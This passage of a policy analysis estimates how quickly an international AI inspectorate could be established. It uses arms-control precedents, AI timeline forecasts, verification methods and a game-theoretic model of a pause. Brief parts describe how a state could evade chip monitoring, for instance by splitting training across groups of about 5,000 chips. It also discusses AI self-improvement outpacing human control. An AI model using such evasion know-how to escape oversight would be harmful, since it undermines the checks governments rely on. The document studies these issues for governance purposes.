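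WHO's members tried to save time by postponing a difficult subject, as other negotiators had done. The Early Notification Convention could take effect without a duty to report weapons accidents, and the CWC could take effect before its members had settled the details of inspections at ordinary chemical plants. But the Pandemic Agreement cannot open for signature without the annex on the postponed subject, so postponement allowed earlier adoption but did not let states join any sooner.

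### Conditions for a fast treaty

The fast treaties needed consent from very few states to enter into force. The 1963 Partial Test Ban and the INF Treaty required ratification only by the governments that had just negotiated them, and the notification convention required consent from any three states. But small groups can also fail to agree. The three countries that negotiated the Partial Test Ban later held talks on a complete test ban and did not reach an agreement.

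Earlier groundwork may affect the speed of a treaty more than the number of states does, and the short timings leave it out. Measured from the first serious efforts, the Partial Test Ban took about eight years and the INF Treaty slightly longer. The notification convention drew on more than twenty years of regional agreements and guidelines. The negotiators in these cases were finishing or simplifying earlier work, so a group starting with an unfamiliar subject would probably take longer.

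Two of the three fast treaties also avoided inspections, and the third, the INF Treaty, confined them mainly to listed sites. Leaving out inspections does not guarantee speed, and the Pandemic Agreement was slow without them. The INF governments included inspections but avoided a long wait after signature by preparing early. It also helped that missiles and their launchers are large, countable objects kept at a limited number of bases. Inspectors of a technology without such clear physical markers would need more preparation to start as quickly.

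Five cases are too few to prove that any one of these features causes speed, and the fast ones are well known partly because they were fast. The features also tend to occur together. Governments that badly want an agreement are likely to narrow its scope, choose an easy entry-into-force clause and start training inspectors early, so the clause and the training may partly reflect a willingness that would have produced a quick treaty anyway. Separating these effects would take a much larger sample, including negotiations that governments abandoned before they had a text.

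## How much time AI development leaves

Whether ten weeks, seven months or seventeen years is quick enough for an AI inspectorate depends on when governments will need one. Many forecasters try to predict when AI systems will be able to do AI research themselves, because such systems could help to build their successors, and progress might then be too fast for any government to respond. Others try to predict when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, which roughly means AI that matches people at most kinds of mental work. Besides an inspectorate, oversight needs methods for checking what a data centre is doing, which also take time to develop, and an agreement that lasts once it is in force.

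### Forecasts of different events

The main published dates run from 2027 to 2050, partly because they are for different events.

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wants to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the company as saying it is "making strong progress" towards a model that can advance the field. The date is OpenAI's own target, not a forecast, and the company has commercial reasons to sound confident, but it also knows more than outsiders about how the work is going.

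The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, revised its AI timelines several times in 2026. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the dates had moved only slightly earlier.

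In September, more than 20 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, published a paper on the pace of AI. According to Exame's *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study* (2026), tentative extrapolations in the paper suggest AI could carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028.

In July 2026, Metaculus, a website where people submit forecasts, showed a forecast date of August 2028 for "weakly general AI" (about 1,800 forecasters) and October 2032 for the "first general AI system" (about 1,900).

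The latest date for AGI comes from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports a survey the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2026. The experts' median date was 2050, and the median among "superforecasters", people with a strong record of prediction, was 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, to which the panel gave a median chance of 80 per cent. Someone who held both of the experts' median views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at only about 40 per cent. To count as AGI in the survey, an AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. An AI could transform AI research long before it met that standard, so the panel's date doesn't directly contradict the earlier ones. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating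 progress.

### What changed in November 2026

All these dates were given before METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published a report on 5 November. METR had worked at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, from 12 August to 29 October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says METR concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-defined tasks. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that the use of AI accounted for about 80 per cent of it.

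Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers.

Five days later the AI Futures Project moved its dates forward again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive during 2027. By this they mean, roughly, AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

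In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Eli Lifland as saying that his median date for the superhuman researcher had been about 2030 before the report. Even in the group's most aggressive model, the chance of an acceleration this large by November had been less than 4 per cent, and Lifland and colleagues could not say with any confidence why the model had been wrong. Their methods gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent, but would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down.

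Britain's AI Security Institute (2026), a government body, wrote to the prime minister on 29 November. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes its view that AI self-improvement without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", though the institute remained highly uncertain. According to a summary by Inc. Russia, the institute thought a substantial speed-up possible as early as 2027. It also listed factors that could prevent this, including shortages of computing power and training data, and AI's difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results.

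The best reason to doubt the early dates is how AI performs in ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares the forecasts with OpenAI's data on tasks inside the company. Between June and October, the length of task that OpenAI's AI could complete 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly than forecast. Naam argues that benchmarks favour tasks with clear right answers, while real research is messier. METR accepts part of this argument, saying that its measure covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the improvement.

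Both findings could be right. Anthropic's researchers mostly use AI as an assistant, so it could double the pace of clear-cut work and still be unable to run a long project alone. In that case, AI would be speeding up research but might take longer to become an independent researcher than the AI Futures Project expects.

| Source | When stated | Event | Date given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
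| OpenAI | 2026 | Automated AI researcher | Target of March 2028 |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| Hinton, Bengio and others | September 2026 | AI completes months-long research projects | Possibly by mid-2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
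| Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | AGI, on a demanding definition | 2050, if it comes before 2100 |

### Which inspection methods are ready

An inspectorate might be legally established and still be unable to tell whether a state was keeping an agreement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimated how close various verification methods were to being usable, assuming that governments would try to cheat with all the resources of a state.

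| Method | What it would check | Readiness as judged in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips and install cameras | Whether declared chips stay where they should | Usable immediately, with access to data centres |
| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | A wide range of claims | Strong precedent |
| Limits on data flowing between groups of chips | Whether the chips are taking part in a large training run | Minor changes to existing technology, plus physical access |
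| Secure processors added to AI chips | What the chips are doing | One design could be ready for fitting in less than two years |
| Chips that report their own location | Where chips are, without a visit | Probably needs better protection against tampering |
| Secure computing areas on existing chips | Whether a state has presented the right model for testing | Basic versions soon, perhaps not secure against states |
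| Repeating a sample of past work in a data centre that both sides trust | Whether records of chip use are true | Difficult, and development has to start early |

The methods at the top of the table need the most access, and most of the more technical ones are designed to need less. Chips that report their own location, for example, would let a government avoid visits to its data centres. Scher and Thiergart conclude that states could probably verify many agreements very soon if necessary, as long as they were willing to let inspectors in. But most of the methods they examined would first require years of research and development. A government that refuses visits until a less intrusive method exists is therefore choosing to wait for that research.

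The secure processors are the most promising of the unfinished methods. Each would sit beside an AI chip and could, for instance, check the chip's memory against the job its owner had declared, without revealing the details. The design could work with existing chips, so states would not have to replace all their hardware. But the two years cover only design and testing, and run from the day someone starts the work. Fitting the devices to large numbers of chips would come afterwards.

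Counting chips also becomes harder as developers learn to spread a training run over many sites. The report suggests that inspectors might have to monitor even fairly small data centres, because a cheating state could divide the work among groups of around 5,000 chips. It recommends tracking chips from the factory, since few companies make them, rather than searching for hidden data centres. That helps with new chips, but inspectors would still need a reliable first count of those already in use. The chemical weapons inspectors' experience with late declarations suggests that this could take months.

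If Anthropic doubled its pace without faster growth in computing power, as METR's findings suggest, an inspectorate that only limited the size of training runs could miss much of what it was meant to control. Scher and Thiergart likewise name better algorithms as one of the main obstacles to verification. Inspectors might have to examine research methods as well as hardware, and companies guard their methods more closely.

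There has been some practical progress since 2024. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic showed that outside specialists can examine a leading developer's research without waiting for new hardware. METR received information on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. The terms were much weaker than an international inspectorate would want, because Anthropic had invited METR and could censor what it published. Before governments could rely on such a visit, they would have to agree on who could see the confidential findings, a question that took chemical weapons negotiators years to settle.

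The AI Security Institute planned to publish draft voluntary standards on monitoring advanced models within weeks of its letter, according to Inc. Russia. These could help inspectors decide what to ask for but would not make the technical methods ready. In November 2026 Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, still considered it an open question whether declarations, audited training records and inspections would work for AI.

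### How long a pause might hold

Governments could gain time by pausing AI development, but the pause might become harder to maintain the longer it lasted. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries, one six months ahead of the other, and examines how long both would have reason to keep to it.

In the model, each country's computing power doubles every six months. Quadrupling the computing power used for research only doubles the pace of research, so that pace doubles once a year. The country that is behind, the follower, advances partly through its own research and partly by copying the leader's methods. If only the leader stopped, the follower would catch up in 12 months. This is longer than its six-month lag because the follower has less left to copy as the gap closes.

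If both countries stop improving their models but keep installing chips, the gap between their models stays the same. But a follower that secretly resumed work a year into the pause would have twice the research capacity it had at the start, and would catch up in 8.6 months. If it resumed after two years, it would need only 5.7 months. Gan calls this catch-up time the response window, since it is how long the leader would have to notice and respond.

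Each government then weighs the pause against cheating. In Gan's example, cooperation is worth 2.5 units to each country, an advance that the other does not answer is worth 3.2, and an open race is worth 1.0. If inspectors catch the cheat in time, the other country restarts its own programme and both end up in the race. Suppose that inspectors would make *m* findings a month on average and that the window lasts *w* months. The chance of catching the cheat in time is then 1 − e^(−*mw*), and cheating does not pay as long as

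1.0 × (1 − e^(−*mw*)) + 3.2 × e^(−*mw*) ≤ 2.5

This simplifies to *mw* ≥ ln(2.2/1.5), or about 0.383. As the window shrinks, the countries therefore need more monitoring to deter cheating.

Monitoring also has a cost, which Gan sets at 27*m* for each country. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will accept a cost above 1.5, and *m* cannot exceed 1.5/27, or about 0.0556. To satisfy both conditions, the window must last at least 0.383/0.0556, or about 6.9 months.

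| Month of the pause | Response window, in months | Monitoring needed, in findings per month | Will both countries pay for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | No |

The window reaches 6.9 months in month 18.9, the last point at which cooperation is worthwhile for both countries. If monitoring cost half as much, they could afford twice as much of it, and cooperation would last through month 31.8. The game stops applying then because a country that cheated any later would not catch up before the pause in the example ends, after 36 months. If monitoring cost twice as much, the agreement would not be worthwhile even on the first day.

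The last workable date also falls, from month 18.9 to month 10.9, if the leader needs two months to restart its programme after a finding. An agreement between more equal rivals is harder to keep. A follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months at the start, so no agreement would hold at the original monitoring cost. Cooperation could last longer, until month 25.5, if both countries also committed to the same safety research and inspectors verified it.

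These results come from assumed inputs. Gan says there is no evidence to guide the values placed on survival and strategic control, and chose the monitoring cost for illustration. The follower's lag and catch-up time come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so the results aren't independent support for that group's forecasts. The dates are also sensitive to how dangerous a race would be. With the much higher risks in the original scenario, cooperation would be workable only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. The general mechanism is more convincing than any of these dates, since it requires only that computing power keep growing while AI models stop advancing.

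Gan's estimates cover how long an agreement would last from the first day of the pause, and don't include the time needed to found an inspectorate. They do affect the order in which governments should act, because the model assumes that monitoring is in place from the start. If governments paused first and then spent a year setting up inspections, only about seven of the 18.9 months would be left when inspectors began work, and nothing would have deterred cheating during that year. The five-year pause that the AI Futures Project has proposed would need much cheaper monitoring than in this example, or other safeguards.

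### Three planning cases

The forecasts fall roughly into three groups, each suggesting a different amount of time after the end of 2026 in which to get oversight working.

| Case | Oversight needed by | Forecasts that support it | Inspection methods likely to be ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| About two years | End of 2028 | OpenAI's target, the September paper, the AI Futures Project, the earlier Metaculus date | Physical inspections and interviews, possibly limits on data flow |
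| About five years | End of 2031 | Lifland's earlier median of about 2030, the later Metaculus date | Secure processors as well, if development starts soon |
| Twenty years or more | Late 2040s | The Forecasting Research Institute's panel | Probably most methods, if governments fund them |

The two-year case allows more time than the newest forecasts do. If the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, governments have about a year at most. Even if an inspectorate could recruit and train its staff in eight months, the Security Council would have to approve it almost at once. The five-year case is a compromise between dates three and six years away, and nobody specifically predicts 2031. It is still useful because it describes a world in which AI research speeds up but long, messy projects hold it back, as Naam's argument suggests they might.

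In the twenty-year case, governments could develop most of the methods in advance, but they would have trouble knowing what to develop because inspectors in the late 2040s might face computers and AI systems quite unlike today's. Treaty negotiators would then have good reason to leave technical details to the organisation, as the founders of the IAEA did.

None of these periods is fully available for founding a body. UNSCOM's ten weeks are counted from the Security Council's vote and the CWC's seventeen years from the start of formal talks, and neither step has been taken for an AI inspectorate. Governments may also learn late that they need an inspectorate. The Indian Express reports that the models behind Anthropic's acceleration were unreleased, and that the company had finished training one of them as early as July. Outsiders learned about this only in November. If the Security Council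 waited for clear public evidence before acting, it could lose several months this way.

Secure processors and an inspectorate can be developed at the same time, however. If the processors take two years to develop and the inspectorate takes eight months to set up, both could be ready in two years, instead of the two years and eight months needed if one followed the other. The processors would be ready by the end of 2028 only if work on them was under way by the start of 2027, and even then there would be no time left to install them. An inspectorate founded for the two-year case would therefore have to begin with people visiting data centres.

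The evidence does not show which case is most likely, but preparing too late would be worse than preparing too early. Governments that assume they have two years when they have twenty will pay for staff and equipment they do not yet need, as the test-ban commission's members have done for almost three decades. But if the systems arrive in two years and governments have planned for twenty, no inspectors will be in place to oversee them.

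## Which route could produce AI oversight in time

The table shows when an AI inspectorate would make its first inspection if governments started work on 1 January 2027 and took as long as they did with each of four earlier inspection systems. In the middle column, the hardest part is already over, and the Security Council votes or a finished treaty opens for signature on that day. In the last column, that is the day talks formally open or a crisis first comes before the Council.

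| Precedent | First inspection, counted from a vote or signature on 1 January 2027 | First inspection, counted from a formal start on 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| UNSCOM | 9 March 2027 | 12 April 2027 |
| INF Treaty | 26 July 2027 | Mid-2033 |
| UNMOVIC | 12 December 2029 | 13 December 2030 |
| CWC | About 20 May 2031 | Mid-March 2044 |

At the CWC's pace, a treaty whose talks opened on 1 January 2027 would enter into force on 13 February 2044 and have its first inspection about a month later.

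Oversight has to be working by the end of 2028 in the two-year planning case, by the end of 2031 in the five-year case and by the late 2040s in the longest case. Measured from the vote or signature, a process as fast as UNSCOM's or the INF Treaty's would meet the 2028 deadline with more than a year to spare, and one as fast as UNMOVIC's or the CWC's would meet the 2031 deadline. Measured from the formal start, only a process as fast as UNSCOM's would meet the 2028 deadline. UNMOVIC's pace would meet the 2031 deadline, the INF Treaty's would miss it by about a year and a half, and the CWC's would meet only the deadline in the late 2040s.

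UNSCOM's 67 days covered only the time to its first site visit, and they began after a war had settled the question of access. An AI inspectorate would mostly have to check what computer chips were doing, month after month, which is closer to UNSCOM's long-term monitoring of Iraqi industry. That monitoring took about three years and nine months to become fully operational. At the same pace, AI monitoring would be fully operational in the autumn of 2030 on this calendar. Without a delay like Iraq's long refusal to accept the monitoring plan, it would be provisionally operational around May 2028, still within the two-year case.

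UNMOVIC's date of late 2029 mainly reflects how long Iraq kept inspectors out. The organisation was minimally ready 255 days after the vote, which would be 13 September 2027 on this timeline. The INF date leaves out about six years of talks, and it doesn't include time for founding an organisation because the two governments inspected each other with their own staff.

For a first inspection by the end of 2028, two governments working at the pace of the INF Treaty would have to sign by 8 June 2028, about seventeen months after talks opened. The Security Council would have to vote by 20 April 2028 to create a body that trained its own staff, as UNMOVIC did. A broad treaty ratified at the CWC's pace would have had to open for signature in August 2024 to meet the same deadline. To have inspectors at work by the end of 2031, it would have to open by mid-August 2027.

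### A Council vote with American and Chinese consent

Most of the leading AI developers are in the United States and China, which are both permanent members of the Security Council. Either country can veto a resolution creating an inspectorate that would enter its data centres, so the Council route is fast only if both consent.

The Security Council could act very quickly if its permanent members agreed. It adopted its resolution on Syria's chemical weapons 13 days after the United States and Russia had agreed on a plan. In the best case for AI, Washington and Beijing would settle the terms and then ask the Council to make them binding on all countries. Even countries that had taken no part in the talks would be bound from the day of the vote, and no legislature would have to ratify the terms. Inspectors might follow within three months to a year, as they have with most of the bodies the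 Council has created.

Other countries might be slow to comply, however, as many were in submitting their reports to the 1540 Committee. An AI resolution would impose heavier duties, and many governments would see it as a deal that two rivals had made without consulting them. If the resolution had an expiry date, a permanent member could also end the inspections by vetoing its renewal.

### Where governments stood in November 2026

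American consent to a UN body looked unlikely in the autumn of 2026. CNews, a Russian technology news site, reports that at a Council meeting in September the American representative firmly opposed both managing AI development globally and handing responsibility to international organisations. China called for restrictions and close cooperation on safety. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, said the opposing position helped some major powers try to keep their technological lead through monopoly.

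The Council took up the subject again on 24 November, in an open debate called by Latvia, that month's president. According to WAM's *Security Council to discuss technology's role in conflict resolution, international security* (2026), the theme was how new technology is changing armed conflict and efforts to end it. That theme did not directly concern inspecting AI companies, but Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, used the debate to ask for common baselines for the most advanced systems and common methods to "evaluate and verify risks".

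He had proposed a deadline the day before, at an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados. The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) quotes him asking governments to develop a multilateral framework "within the next year", with "independent and credible oversight". The deadline would be November 2027, much sooner than even the two-year case.

The framework may not include an inspectorate, though. Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* ("Humanity must keep control of its own world") explains that the summit's organisers wanted common principles and methods that states could adapt to their own systems, rather than a treaty or binding rules. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for technology, said the framework should help each country develop its own ways of assessing and managing risk. Guterres also leaves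 office at the beginning of 2027, so his successor would have to complete the project.

By the UN's recent standards, a year is a short time to found an oversight body. The General Assembly created an independent scientific panel on AI in August 2025, but the panel did not have its members until February 2026. Filling the seats took about six months, even though the panel reviews evidence and has no inspectors to train.

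The Assembly cannot make up for the missing American consent either. In late November its Second Committee approved a Russian-drafted resolution on civilian uses of AI by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), citing the UN, gives 47 abstentions, while CNews gives 42. On either count, fewer than half of the participating states voted in favour, and the United States and the European Union objected. The full Assembly was due to consider the text in December. Adoption would not oblige any state to admit inspectors, because Assembly resolutions on such subjects are not binding.

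The United States and China have been more willing to talk to each other. They held their first dialogue on AI in September, as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House then said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the next round would be on 27 November and that the two sides had agreed on a channel for reporting major AI incidents. It is unconfirmed whether the November round took place.

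The agenda was still at an early stage. Three days before the planned meeting, Gilad Abiri (2026) suggested in a commentary for the Chinese outlet Caixin that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. An inspectorate would come well after that.

Presidents Trump and Xi also met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that both leaders wanted people to remain involved in any military decision that uses AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced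 AI chips.

Trump's position is unclear. He said that he and Xi both wanted AI regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, but VOA quotes him opposing "any form of globalist regulation". These statements are compatible if he would accept rules agreed between two governments but not rules from an international body. That reading favours a bilateral agreement over the UN, but it rests on a few remarks. The US and China had no joint text and had not exchanged lists of data centres, whereas the INF governments had a joint text and had exchanged equivalent lists before inspections began. The US and China were probably closer to the stage the INF governments had reached when talks opened in 1981 than to the signing in 1987.

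### A treaty for every country

A broad treaty would put all its members under the same rules, and no one could veto its inspectors' continued work. It would also reach countries where developers might move to avoid limits elsewhere. The drawback is that a treaty takes a long time, but governments that want one could have it before 2044, because the CWC's seventeen years include long periods when the superpowers were hardly negotiating.

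A better estimate of the best case combines the faster stages of other treaties. At the pace of the test-ban talks, a treaty would open for signature at the end of August 2029. If states then ratified it as quickly as they did the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the new treaty would enter into force around the end of April 2031. With staff already trained, inspections could begin in June 2031, about six months before the deadline in the five-year case. But if ratification took as long as it did for the Chemical Weapons Convention, the first inspection would not take place until January 2034.

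The later date is more credible because AI negotiators would have much less prior work on verification to draw on than the test-ban negotiators did. No plausible version of this route would put inspectors in place by the end of 2028.

The entry-into-force clause would also be awkward. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 countries, requires only five ratifications for its 2024 AI convention to take effect, at least three of them from its own members. But that convention has no international inspectors, so a government gives up little by joining before its rivals do. The United States and China would probably not accept inspections of their data centres unless both were bound. A clause could require ratification by those two and any twenty other states, so that only the United States and China could block the treaty on their own.

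### Two founders and an open door

A small agreement would start with the two countries whose consent matters most and admit others later. The fullest draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that regards superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability in every kind of mental work) as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Those two would be the first members of the coalition's Executive Council, which could add others as needed. The council would be kept small so that fewer governments had to approve each change to the rules.

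The draft would limit the computation developers may use to train an AI system, measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a level that several existing models exceed. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. Any concentration of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility. The coalition would also prohibit some research, because better algorithms can make AI more capable without larger training runs.

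Scher and colleagues say that starting depends on political will, and they set no date. They accept that it does not exist yet and want a text ready for when it does. They also describe a staged version that builds up to the full agreement. With only two founders, it could enter into force once both had ratified, as the INF Treaty did. If each were 95 per cent likely to ratify, the chance of both doing so would be about 90 per cent.

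If the two governments signed such an agreement by June 2028 and put it into effect as quickly as the INF Treaty, inspectors could be in data centres by the end of that year. It is the only treaty among these options with a realistic chance of meeting the two-year deadline, though that chance is slim given the state of the dialogue.

The INF comparison makes inspection under the MIRI draft look easier than it would be. INF inspectors visited sites that the other government had already listed. A threshold of 16 chips would cover a very large number of computer rooms, many of which their owners would have to declare for the first time. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence and law-enforcement agencies to help find the chips, using supply records, electricity consumption, whistleblowers and inspections of suspected sites. That sounds more like UNSCOM's search of Iraq than an exchange of missile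 lists. A staged agreement could begin with the largest data centres and reach the rest later, but a government that distrusted its rival might refuse to sign if it thought the early stages left too many chips unmonitored.

Countries outside the agreement are another difficulty. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but could not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next closest country would probably need a couple of years, so the founders would have perhaps two years to bring in other capable states. The CWC took almost four years to collect 65 ratifications, but far fewer countries could train a leading AI system. A Council resolution could cover those countries sooner, and the United States and China, its two most likely opponents, would by then be sponsoring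 it.

The AI Futures Project gives dates for a similar idea. In its Plan A, as Gan summarises it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They pause development in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and resume it in 2040. During the pause, each country declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and developers train new systems only at audited sites.

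Plan A leaves six years between agreement and pause, which would allow for considerable delay. If governments signed in January 2029 and ratified at the CWC's pace, inspectors would begin work in May 2033, still well before the pause. But a 2029 agreement would miss the deadline in the two-year case. It would also come after the date when the same group now expects a superhuman AI researcher, assuming nobody slows development. If AI reaches the level of top experts in 2028, governments won't have the six years of preparation that the plan assumes. Plan A fits the five-year case better, but even then governments would have to install most of the inspection system by 2031.

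How an agreement ends can also affect how soon states sign it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), a workshop paper from July, surveys arms control and environmental treaties and finds that none specifies conditions for ending the whole treaty. It recommends limiting AI for a fixed period. A new organisation, founded at the start of that period, would work out when the limits could safely be relaxed. Negotiators would then not have to agree in advance on what counts as safe, which could remove one of the hardest arguments from the talks.

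Finke would also let a state withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice. The notice period is based on how quickly a country outside the agreement might catch up by building a large data centre, which has taken as little as about four months. Such short notice should make it easier for a nervous government to sign. But UNMOVIC needed eight months to train its first staff, so a founding member could sign, change its mind and leave before a new inspectorate was ready to visit it. Starting the notice period only after the first round of inspections would prevent this, though it might deter a state from signing.

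The paper assumes that all NATO members and China, 33 states in total, sign together. If all 33 had to ratify, and each were independently 95 per cent likely to do so, the agreement would have only an 18 per cent chance of taking effect. Requiring only the United States, China and any ten others would raise the chance to about 90 per cent, almost the same as for two states. A wider group therefore need not delay the start, as long as the agreement does not give every member a veto. Negotiating with 33 governments would probably still take longer than with two.

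### Work that can start at signature

An agreement with its own international staff could not match the INF pace unless recruitment began early. If an AI organisation waited for ratification before hiring anyone and then prepared at UNMOVIC's pace, its first inspection would come about fourteen months after signature, even if both legislatures acted as quickly as they did in 1988. A preparatory commission created on the day of signature would cut this to eight to nine months.

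Such a commission could do more for AI than its predecessor did for chemical weapons, because part of the work can happen outside data centres. Scher and colleagues list several ways to find chips without entering a building, such as tracing sales and studying electricity use. A commission could fund the development of secure processors and, if the few countries that produce chips cooperated, start a register of newly made ones. The register would show roughly how many chips there were and where, but not what they were computing. Inspectors could check that only if a treaty were in force or provisionally applied.

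However, a commission speeds up only the last stage of a treaty, once a text has been agreed, and for AI the long, uncertain stage comes before signature. A commission could also make ratification seem less urgent, as the test-ban network may have done. A government that received a rival's chip figures through the commission might feel it had most of what it wanted without opening its own data centres. To avoid this, signatories could share the register only with states that had ratified.

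### A text and inspectors ready for a crisis

Governments can write a draft and train people without any signatures. Scher and colleagues argue for such preparation because leaders, once they decide to act, will need measures ready to negotiate and adopt quickly. Earlier crises support this argument, since the drafters of the convention after Chernobyl and UNSCOM's inspectors both drew on years of earlier work.

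Training staff in advance would probably save the most time. Suppose an AI accident on 1 January 2028 persuaded every permanent member to act, and the Council took 34 days to agree on a resolution, as it did after the Gulf War. The vote would come on 4 February. If the body then had to recruit and train staff at UNMOVIC's pace, it would be ready on 16 October. If the experts were already trained and practical arrangements were in place, as they were for UNMOVIC in November 2002, inspections could start 19 days after the vote, on 23 February. Preparation would save almost eight months, while AI might be advancing faster than ever before.

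A prepared text could save even more time, but it is harder to say how much. Australia's model treaties helped in the chemical weapons and test-ban talks, but only after years of negotiation. A text that no government has negotiated is only a proposal, and it would be more useful if officials from several countries, ideally including the United States and China, had worked through it informally and marked the clauses they could not accept.

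The text would also need regular revision. Scher and colleagues expect better algorithms and data to make AI trained at their 10^24 limit more capable, perhaps much more capable, by the time an agreement takes effect. They also warn that chips will spread and that some kinds of progress may make reliable monitoring impossible. A text written in 2025 could therefore be too permissive by 2028, or rely on inspection methods that no longer work.

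Relying on a crisis to create political will is much riskier than preparing for one. An accident might be too small to change anyone's mind, or so large that inspectors could no longer help. It might also deepen the rivalry between governments, particularly if each blamed the other's developers. Even after COVID-19, WHO's Pandemic Agreement has not yet entered into force.

Preparation is still worth paying for, because every other route would use the same people and methods, and it can start without a change of policy in Washington. UNMOVIC had only 42 professional staff when it declared itself able to start work, so a group of medium-sized countries could afford a similar effort. They could write the founding text, train a roster of inspectors and hold trial inspections in their own data centres. To practise at the largest sites, where most of the leading systems are trained, they would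 need an invitation from an American or Chinese company or its government.
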